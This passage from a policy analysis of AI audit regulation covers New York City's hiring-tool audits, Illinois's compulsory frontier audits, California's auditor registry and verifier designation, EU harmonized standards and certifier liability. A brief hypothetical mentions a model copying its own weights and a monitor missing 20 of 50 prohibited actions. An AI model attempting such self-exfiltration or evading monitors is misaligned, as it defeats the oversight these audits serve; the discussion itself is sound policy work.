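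*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 auditors and other practitioners, explains some of the silence. It concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies thought their tools were exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. Interviewees also disagreed about who was a legitimate auditor, and the study identified four kinds, which offered different services. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but the account fits what the students found.

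The city did little to find offenders. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 such cases.

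A standard-setting body could have solved part of this by setting minimum qualifications for auditors and listing the records that employers must hand over. But it could not have made employers admit that the law covered their tools, because the exemption was in the city's own rules. It also could not have made the department investigate more thoroughly. New York's experience is therefore weak evidence that private standards would have made the law effective. It is fairly strong evidence that requiring audits achieves little when companies can decide whether the requirement applies to them and nobody checks.

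### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Senate passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026.

The audit duty applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and whose models were trained with exceptionally large amounts of computing power. Freeman Mathis & Gary, a law firm, notes that the act applies even if a developer develops, deploys or operates a model only partly in Illinois. The revenue and computing thresholds make it much clearer who is covered than New York City's law does. Calder knows its revenue and how much computing power it used to train Heron, so it could not exempt itself by giving a convenient account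 of how people use the model.

A developer must hire its auditor by January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks each year whether the developer complied with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The act mainly requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, issue reports before releasing new models, and report serious incidents. The auditor therefore examines Calder's conduct and does not have to certify that Heron is safe.

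The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and send the results to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. Carahsoft also says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, which presumably rules out owning shares but not being paid the audit fee, since the developer hires the auditor.

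Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins 2026). These fines are small for companies of this size, but they may be enough to make developers buy an audit. The maximum first fine roughly matches Brundage and colleagues' estimate of what a fairly thorough audit costs. A missing report would be obvious, so a developer that skipped a $1 million audit could expect to be fined about that much in the first year and three times as much in the next.

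The penalties do much less to make the audit a good one. Calder could save perhaps $700,000 a year by choosing a $300,000 audit over a $1 million one, and nobody could easily prove that the cheaper audit broke the law. Calder also chooses its own auditor and has a reason to avoid a strict one, because the report goes to the attorney general and any violation the auditor finds would give the state evidence against Calder.

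### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety. TechNet pointed out during the debate that AI has no such national standards. Accountants use that name for the AICPA's rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover matters such as planning an audit and gathering enough evidence, but not how to test whether a developer's monitoring would catch a model copying its own weights.

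Suppose Calder's framework promises "effective monitoring" of Heron inside the company. An accounting firm might confirm that Calder has a monitoring policy, that somebody reviews the alerts and that the review logs are complete. A specialist evaluator might have Heron attempt 50 prohibited actions and count the alerts. Both could claim to have followed the act, but only the evaluator would discover that the monitor missed 20 of the 50 actions.

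Much of the first round of Illinois audits could avoid this problem by checking facts about dates, such as whether a report was published before a model's release.

Illinois has about a year to fill the gap. The act directs the state's emergency management agency to issue guidance in consultation with the attorney general. If that power extends to audits, the agency could name standards that auditors may use, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for access, and require every auditor to list the tests it ran. Otherwise, a judge would probably have to decide what is "generally accepted" in a profession that is still forming when the first dispute over a weak audit goes to court.

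The Illinois market is also too small to create that profession. Even if the act covered six developers, yearly audits at Brundage and colleagues' lowest level would bring in $1.8 million to $3.6 million in total, a small fraction of the donations that METR alone secured in 2026. The audits will probably go to organizations with other income, mainly large accounting and consulting firms, some of which also sell other services to developers.

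### Registration in California

California's legislators tried to require audits before they regulated auditors. According to the bill's digest on LegiPlex, SB 1047 would have made developers hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, originally required independent audits from 2030. Its sponsors dropped that requirement to answer opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors but don't require developers to be audited.

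AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

This definition is narrower than public discussion of "AI auditors" suggests. If Calder hired a firm to check whether it was following the safety framework that SB 53 requires, the firm would need to register. An evaluator that spent three weeks measuring Heron's hacking skill probably would not, because it would be testing the model rather than Calder's controls. The registry could therefore not cover much of the work that METR, Apollo Research and similar groups do.

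Registration is also closer to filing a form than to earning a license, because the agency does not have to test auditors' competence. An auditor must submit its business details, the state laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information and must state that registration is not an endorsement. Buyers will at least be able to compare auditors' stated methods, which they can seldom do now.

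The rules on audit reports are stronger. Each report must contain:

- the scope, the results and the documents that support them
- possible remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company followed its own safety protocols, as far as these fall within the audit's scope
- anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access
- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the law's requirements

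A rule like the one on gaps would have required OpenAI's outside investigators to list everything they could not see in the Hugging Face case, which they largely chose to do anyway. But under California's AB 1405, an auditor has to give its report only to the audited company, and no one has to publish it or send it to the state. Illinois requires publication, but law firms' published summaries of its law include no comparable professional rules for auditors. A developer working under both laws could therefore have a better-documented audit than either state alone would get.

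### Conflicts of interest under AB 1405

A registered auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count. An auditor also may not check its own work, such as a monitoring system it designed for the client. To perform a covered audit of Anthropic, Accenture would have to show that its business group devoted to selling Claude does not impair its objectivity, which would be difficult.

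The rules on changing jobs are looser. An auditing firm may not assign a person who held a responsible job in the audited area during the past 12 months. But the ban on seeking or accepting a job with the client applies only while a person is taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill extended that ban for 12 months afterward. Under the final law, an auditor could sign a favorable report on Calder on Friday and begin talking to Calder about a job on Monday. The looser rule keeps scarce specialists in the field, but it weakens protection against the least visible kind of pressure, the prospect of a job with the client.

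The law treats licensed accountants who comply with their own profession's standards as meeting its rules on both reports and independence. Accountants therefore do not have to follow two codes of conduct, but two firms could do the same audit under different rules. When the agency finds that an accountant has violated the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates, though the board has no particular expertise in AI.

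Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditing firm may not punish an employee who does so. For a violation, the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 contains no schedule of fines. Removal will be a serious penalty for a firm that depends on covered audits for its income, but the agency does not routinely inspect firms to find out which ones deserve removal. The PCAOB, by contrast, inspects the largest audit firms every year.

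### What a designated verifier gains

SB 813 creates a tier above registration. The Government Operations Agency can designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organization if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use.

The agency must write the criteria, and the law requires it to consider at least skill in assessing risk, qualified staff, control of conflicts of interest, and independence from the company being assessed. The company may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. This bans a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't address the more common pressure on an IVO, which is that the developer can hire a different one the next year.

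The agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. These must take account of conflicts of interest, poor documentation, failure to follow appropriate standards, false statements in applications or reports, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Cybersecurity matters because an evaluator with access to a frontier model's weights is an attractive target for thieves.

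Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods and describe any changes in its governance, its funding or the information in its application. It does not have to include what the IVO found at any developer.

No law reserves any kind of audit for designated IVOs, and SB 813 states that developers need not hire one to develop or deploy a model. Designation gives an IVO a credential and gives its clients some evidence to use in court, since an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Whether those benefits justify the cost of applying will depend on how much weight customers, insurers and judges give them.

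The final law is also much narrower than its earlier versions. The first would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms, and these organizations could have certified models and withdrawn certificates. The July 2026 version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes, would have had a seven-member state commission write a minimum standard for compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The final law includes neither the certificates nor the commission. The agency must consider existing standards from elsewhere when it decides which auditors are qualified, so California will judge the auditors without deciding what they should require of a model.

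### Which deadlines apply

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an order that brought forward the agency's work. Summaries of the order give inconsistent dates. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives May 1, 2027, for the registry in its main text but December 1 in its list of deadlines. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) resolves the inconsistency by citing the sections of each law.

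| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the registry of auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | No change |

The order binds state agencies but cannot change a statute, so the ban still begins in 2029. For about 13 months, auditors will be able to register but won't have to. The order sets a date for publishing the criteria but not for designating the first IVO. It creates no rights enforceable in court, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will be governor when both of the agency's deadlines arrive.

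If the agency meets the May date, its criteria will exist eight months before Illinois's audits begin. A developer could then hire a California-designated IVO for its Illinois audit, so the designation would be useful before California requires any audits.

### The software industry's objections

BSA, the software trade group, objected that California was designating verifiers before deciding what needed checking, and the enacted law does not resolve this. Its supporters can reply that auditors need time to hire and train people, so a state that waits until audits are compulsory will have too few auditors. New York City's auditors had to work out their roles when audits were already required. But firms may not invest in becoming IVOs if no client needs one. Illinois's requirement helps, but a market of a few million dollars a year is a weak incentive.

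SB 813 only partly addresses BSA's complaint about missing qualifications. Applicants must document their competence, and the agency must consider whether they employ people with enough technical expertise, but the bill still requires none of the credentials that BSA listed. The agency could add them to its criteria by May. Accreditation would be the easiest to adopt, because national accreditation bodies already do this work in other fields.

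Companies also fear paying for the same audit several times, and the industry got most of what it wanted on this point. The agency must align its procedures with existing professional standards where practicable and let companies reuse audits that satisfy substantially similar requirements. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems, but including them gives the IVOs' future clients a say in the rules for IVOs.

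Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced SB 813, defended it in the committee's July analysis as a way to get standards from independent experts and academics "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology". This argument fits the July version better than the law that passed, which no longer requires the state to develop safety standards. The law does require the agency to review its criteria for auditors regularly.

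The California Chamber of Commerce worried that voluntary standards would become compulsory in practice, and there is already some sign of this. The law firm's article on Mondaq recommends that developers document their decision about whether to have an audit, and that investors follow up when a company has no audit record. Although SB 813 imposes no duty on developers, those without an audit may soon have to explain why to their investors. This pressure would be useful if it led developers to buy careful audits, but it would mostly benefit auditors if any audit were enough.

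Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois act's Senate sponsor, argued in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats for acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Her argument explains the urgency, but the act's focus on conduct better answers TechNet's point about subjective judgments.

Industry groups also often object that different state laws create a patchwork. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions and requirements, and OpenAI has endorsed them as a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The main difference is the audit requirement. A single report that satisfied Illinois and met California's rules on content would cost developers much less than two audits, and neither state's law seems to prevent it.

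### California considers doing both

Newsom's order also asked the agency to recommend stronger laws by November 16, 2026. It listed four ideas, including placing IVOs inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers and requiring independent verification of their safety frameworks and risk reports. That verification would follow standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization", so a private verifier would judge both the developer and the standard.

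The agency's report recommends reversing that part of the order. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into testing procedures and give the state their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state could revoke the license of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise.

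This is close to the regulatory market that Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts who advised on the report, has advocated for years. In an important departure from her design, the report suggests that state officials, instead of developers, could assign evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators face "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Assignment by the state would relieve much of that pressure, as random assignment did in Gujarat, and is stronger than anything in the two enacted laws.

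The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This seems a poor choice of tax because it adds more to the price of a thorough audit than a superficial one, and the money would not go to evaluators or their supervisor. It might not raise much either. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, $3 million of basic audits would yield $300,000 a year. Spending on the scale of Anthropic's $200 million a year would yield $20 million, but a levy on developers' revenue could raise the same amount without discouraging thorough audits.

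None of this is law yet, and Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes the obstacles. Wiblin hosts a podcast about AI risk and strongly supports the plan, so his account of them is more persuasive than his optimism. There are too few qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth, and the state would have to fund and hire staff to license them. Developers could sue, arguing that the law violates free speech or due process or reaches beyond California's borders. A law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Legislators could have it take effect about three months after passage by passing it as an urgent measure, which needs a two-thirds majority, or in a special session.

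Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature, which returns on December 7. According to Wiblin, Becerra mentioned the standards, independent verification, incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers when welcoming the report. Anthropic called the report encouraging on independent evaluation. The committee's account of SB 53 is still a reason for caution, because California's legislators have dropped a compulsory audit before.

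Wiblin adds that the report approvingly cites Guidelight AI Standards, which has drafted standards for frontier developers. If the state adopted parts of those drafts, a private body would influence the rules without having authority over anyone. Legislators or an agency would still choose the text and could change it later. States have adopted the electrical code in a similar way, with the same risk that busy officials will copy a document without asking who wrote it.

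### A federal license

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July 2026, would move the licensing of IVOs to the federal Commerce Department. California's agency is to decide whether to revoke a license based on the IVO's own conduct, such as whether it kept proper records, while the federal bill would also allow revocation for shortfalls in the models the IVO verified. That may lead IVOs to avoid the riskiest developers, which most need checking.

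Congress had not passed the bill by early December, which leaves AI audit laws to the states for now. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Wiblin reports that a law overriding state AI rules is also very unlikely in the final weeks of this Congress.

If Congress returns to the idea of licensing AI auditors, it will need to decide what happens to auditors that California has already approved. Replacing state approval with a federal license would spare auditors from applying twice, but one administration would then control all the licenses. Congress could avoid that by setting a federal minimum and letting states add conditions for audits under their own laws.

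## The legal effect of a certificate and the liability of the certifier

A license determines who may sign a certificate, but other rules determine how the certificate helps its holder in court or before a regulator, and who pays if it was wrong. Legislators need to settle these last two questions together, because if a law shields a certified developer from lawsuits, an injured person may be able to sue only the certifier, or nobody.

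### Four strengths of legal effect

Suppose a hospital uses Calder's model Heron to check medication orders, and a fault leads to wrong doses. The injured patients sue Calder for negligence, so they have to prove that it did not take reasonable care. Calder answers that a private verifier had certified Heron. The law could treat that answer in four ways, from strongest to weakest:

- **Immunity:** Calder wins however careless it was, unless it meant to cause harm.
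- **Rebuttable presumption:** The court assumes that Calder was careful, and the patients must produce evidence to overcome that assumption.
- **Relevant evidence:** The jury hears about the certificate and decides how much weight it deserves.
- **No effect:** The certificate does not help Calder's defense.

The stronger the certificate's legal effect, the less reason Calder has to keep looking for faults after getting it. Suppose Calder could spend $2 million on extra tests that would remove a 5% chance of a failure costing patients $100 million. The tests would prevent an average of $5 million in harm, so they are worth doing, but whether Calder would benefit from doing them depends on how likely a court is to make it pay for the harm. The probabilities in this table are invented.

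| Effect of the certificate | Chance that Calder has to pay after a failure | Average damages the tests would save Calder | Do the tests pay for themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $4 million | Yes |
| Relevant evidence | 60% | $3 million | Yes |
| Strong presumption of care | 30% | $1.5 million | No |
| Immunity | 0% | $0 | No |

Legal protection of this kind, called a safe harbor, can still reduce harm if it leads developers to accept checks that no law requires and the verifier finds faults the developers would have missed.

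The reward is weak where it is most needed, though, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If Calder had only $20 million, it would expect to pay an average of $0.8 million (5% × 80% × $20 million) without a certificate. Protection from those lawsuits would be worth no more than that to Calder, which is less than a thorough audit costs, so it would skip the tests. Safe harbors are therefore a poor tool for disasters whose damages exceed a developer's assets.

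American law gives manufacturers something close to immunity for medical devices that pass the strictest review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state lawsuits over such devices. But a public agency reviews these devices, and its staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given private certificates nearly the same effect. Certification by an organization that the attorney general had designated would have been an "affirmative defense", which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". A defendant that proved it had the certificate would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct.

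Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation and that legal clarity would encourage companies to meet up-to-date safety requirements. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told legislators that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as certifiers.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the defense as "near total immunity". In its example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer, because the harm came from carelessness, not intent. The certifier might lose its designation, but the bill gave the family no claim against it either.

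The committee also thought the defense would discourage companies from investigating certified products, since knowledge of a danger could help prove intent. And certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards, because their certificates would be worth much more to clients.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members make their living from such lawsuits, pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good standard, and argued that injured people should not lose their rights because of a bad one. This is the best argument against immunity, since nobody yet knows which AI safety standards are good.

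In response to these concerns, the bill's author replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. The presumption protected only developers, so the company with the self-driving cars would no longer have been protected. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

The presumption was much weaker than it sounds. In a negligence case the injured person already has to prove carelessness. If the patients' expert testified that Calder had skipped an obvious test, that testimony would support their claim and could also defeat the presumption. The main benefit to Calder might have been that jurors heard the word "presumed". The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the change might encourage lawsuits and make them more complex.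 A rule that favors defendants seems unlikely to lead to more lawsuits, but longer trials are plausible, because the parties would also argue about whether the certificate was valid.

By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption, and the Senate's floor analysis listed no liability rule in its place. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, then complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The complaint had some merit, because a voluntary certificate with no legal effect offers a developer little besides a better reputation.

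The final wording came from amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in July. Under the enacted text, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law also bars liability based solely on failure to meet a standard.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court ruled that an industry's usual practice does not settle what counts as reasonable care. Likewise, an AI developer that follows its industry's usual standard can argue that it was careful, but a jury can still disagree.

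The clause does make it harder for a judge to keep an audit out of a trial, which can help either side. Calder could tell the jury that it had Heron audited. The patients could then ask to see the report, which would be their best evidence if the auditor had warned about wrong doses. A developer that expects this may ask for a narrow audit that is unlikely to find anything embarrassing.

The wording also leaves unclear which audits count. It dates from the July version, under which a state commission would have published its own standards, making this easy to tell. Now a court may have to decide whether a standard is "identified" under the law if the state agency considered it when setting its criteria for auditors but did not endorse it. The agency could prevent this dispute by publishing a list of identified standards.

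For now, it still seems right for courts to treat a certificate only as relevant evidence. Giving it more legal weight would require them to defer to pass marks that nobody can yet justify for most dangerous AI abilities.

### The presumption of conformity in Europe

The EU uses a presumption too, but it mainly affects regulators. Under the AI Act, a product that follows a "harmonized standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden to public authorities, which must prove that the product does not conform.

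A private text acquires this effect in several steps:

1. The Commission, the EU's executive, asks the private European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC for a standard on a particular requirement.
2. Their joint AI committee drafts it. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join through national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend as observers.
3. The Commission reviews the finished text against the act.
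4. If the text is adequate, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

EN 18286 is the only standard under the AI Act to have completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and it took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It specifies the quality management system that a provider of AI systems must have. The Commission asked for a new text because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the act's.

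EN 18286 covers how a company organizes its work. The Commission has also requested standards on subjects such as accuracy, robustness, human oversight and cybersecurity. Until those take effect, no developer can claim the presumption of conformity for how its system behaves.

The standards are very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the revised deadline as August 2025, but a Council of the EU presentation gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible, because the Commission revised its request only in June 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both of the revised dates for most of the standards.

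*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists these delays among the reasons for changing the AI Act. The requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and biometric identification now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. The private bodies' missed deadlines therefore helped postpone these requirements. A legislature that relies on private standards should have a fallback, such as the AI Act's provision allowing the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards organizations fail to deliver.

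CEN and CENELEC also shortened their procedure as an exceptional and temporary measure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard that does well in public consultation can skip the formal vote, and the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. If a commenter finds a loophole, companies may be able to use it until that version appears, and regulators will have to presume that they comply.

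### When an outsider has to check

A European developer can often gain the presumption without a certifier. If Calder adapted Heron to rank job applicants, the AI Act would let the company assess its own system and sign its own declaration. Calder would gain the presumption by following the standard, and no outsider would have to confirm beforehand that it had done so.

Certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people in a crowd, are the main exception. Their providers must use a notified body, a private certifier appointed by an EU state, unless they have applied harmonized standards in full, when they may assess themselves instead. Completing the standards would therefore reduce the number of compulsory outside checks. This makes sense if a standard is so exact that any competent person would apply it the same way, but that will be difficult to achieve for accuracy or human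 oversight.

There may be few certifiers to choose from. BSI is still waiting to be designated, and Biometric Update reported in October that DEKRA, a German company that also offers assessments of biometric AI, had not announced a designation. Until BSI is designated, its biometric assessment helps customers prepare for the legal procedure but does not give them a certificate that counts toward it.

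The 2026 amendments ease the shortage by letting notified bodies that already assess products under certain other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, assess AI in those products for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products apply, so these bodies will need a full designation to continue.

The Commission is also responsible for assessing systems before sale if they need an outside check and the European AI Office supervises them, which it does mainly when the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. If Calder turned Heron into a biometric identification tool, a public body would therefore be in charge of the check.

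No presumption is available yet for frontier models themselves. The act allows harmonized standards for general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It recommends a code of practice instead, which helps a developer demonstrate compliance but does not shift the burden of proof.

The presumption also does not protect a company from claims by people its product injures. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a court can find an AI product defective even if the product meets every harmonized standard, because the standards are voluntary.

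### Private texts as public law

Once a private standard has this much effect, courts start to treat it as law. In the leading European case, James Elliott Construction sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt, after a youth center it had built in Dublin cracked. The builder blamed the crushed rock under the floors, which contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. Their contract relied on a harmonized standard for such rock, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret a text that a private body had written.

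In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised its development and published the reference that gave it legal effect. But the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract. If a company and a regulator disagree about the meaning of "human oversight" in an AI standard, judges may therefore have the final say, not the committee that wrote the standard.

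*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v. Commission* (2024) began when two nonprofits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonized standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards organizations' copyright, and a lower EU court agreed. The Court of Justice reversed that decision. It reasoned that people must be able to read the law that applies to them, and that this interest outweighed the standards organizations' commercial interest. It did not decide whether the standards were protected by copyright. In the United States, Public.Resource.Org had won a similar case in 2023 over posting standards that governments had written into law.

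Free access to standards helps patients, journalists and small companies check a developer's claims. It also threatens the income of organizations that sell their standards, and these organizations may then depend more on the companies whose employees write the standards. Public money, or a compulsory levy like the one that supports FASB's accounting standards, would be a better replacement for the lost income.

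The public cannot tell from a finished standard how the committee chose its wording. In 2025, a nongovernmental organization complained that the Commission was not doing enough to make the drafting of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), dated November 25. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Without the Commission's review, private organizations would be writing EU law with almost no public check.

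### The certificate for PIP's breast implants

One of the worst European failures of a private certificate involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold them to hundreds of thousands of women in dozens of countries. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its official file. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. PIP went out of business, and a court later convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

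TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, had been PIP's notified body since 1997. It approved the design file and audited the quality system. Between November 1998 and January 2008 it visited PIP eight times and announced every visit. It did not examine the company's business records or have an implant tested. The certificate was therefore based on a quality system that was sound on paper, while the factory was making implants that differed from the approved design.

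Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under EU law to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. However, if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left each country's law to determine whether patients could claim damages from a careless certifier.

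Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients.

French courts took longer and disagreed. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeals court cleared it in 2015. France's highest court overturned the appeals court's decision in 2018. In May 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came to light, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained throughout that PIP deceived it too.

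*Schmitt* helps explain the disagreement between the courts. If a certifier's duty to investigate further depends on warning signs, the parties in each case will argue about what the certifier should have noticed. A standard for AI auditors could settle much of this in advance by listing the signs that require further investigation. For example, if Calder's cloud bills showed far more computing than its declared training runs needed, the auditor would have to find out what else the company was training. Schmitt's lawyers said that the same kind of check, comparing purchases with declared production, would have exposed PIP.

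The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act requires periodic audits, during which the notified body may run further tests, but it does not expressly require surprise visits. Assessors of biometric AI will mostly examine technical documentation and a quality management system, as TÜV Rheinland did at PIP, though they can also examine the model and its data where applicable.

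### What an auditor owes to strangers

American courts have long limited who can sue a careless auditor. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied 32 signed copies for the company to show lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent and its managers had falsified the books. Ultramares Corporation, which had relied on the certificate in lending the company money, sued the auditors.

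In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that Ultramares could not recover for ordinary negligence because it was not the auditors' client. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a momentary slip could otherwise expose auditors to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a fraud claim to proceed, since auditors who certify something they have no real basis for believing may be deceiving their readers.

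Many states later widened the rule to cover people the auditor knew would rely on the work. California, home to several leading AI developers, took a middle position in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Outsiders there generally cannot sue an auditor for negligence, but they can sue over careless misstatements in a report if the auditor specifically intended it for them.

Cardozo's worry applies strongly to AI. Millions of people might use Heron, and an evaluator that signed a favorable report could not estimate how many might have a claim. But *Ultramares* concerned a lender's financial loss, and courts have been more willing to hold certifiers liable for physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The publisher had encouraged shoppers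 to rely on the seal and profited from doing so. An AI verifier that sold a mark of trust for display to consumers would be in a similar position. An evaluator that published test results with a clear account of their limits would face much less risk of liability.

### Liability for small nonprofit evaluators

In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups insisted that AI auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for negligence as well as misconduct. The groups' members would benefit if auditors shared the blame for failures, or if the risk of liability kept auditors out of the market, but it is reasonable to demand this of firms that sell certificates.

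Liability would counteract the pressure to please a paying client. In the earlier example of an evaluator with two clients, honesty was more profitable only if the chance of a lenient report being exposed was above 60%. If exposure also made the evaluator liable for $10 million in damages, that threshold would fall to 10%.

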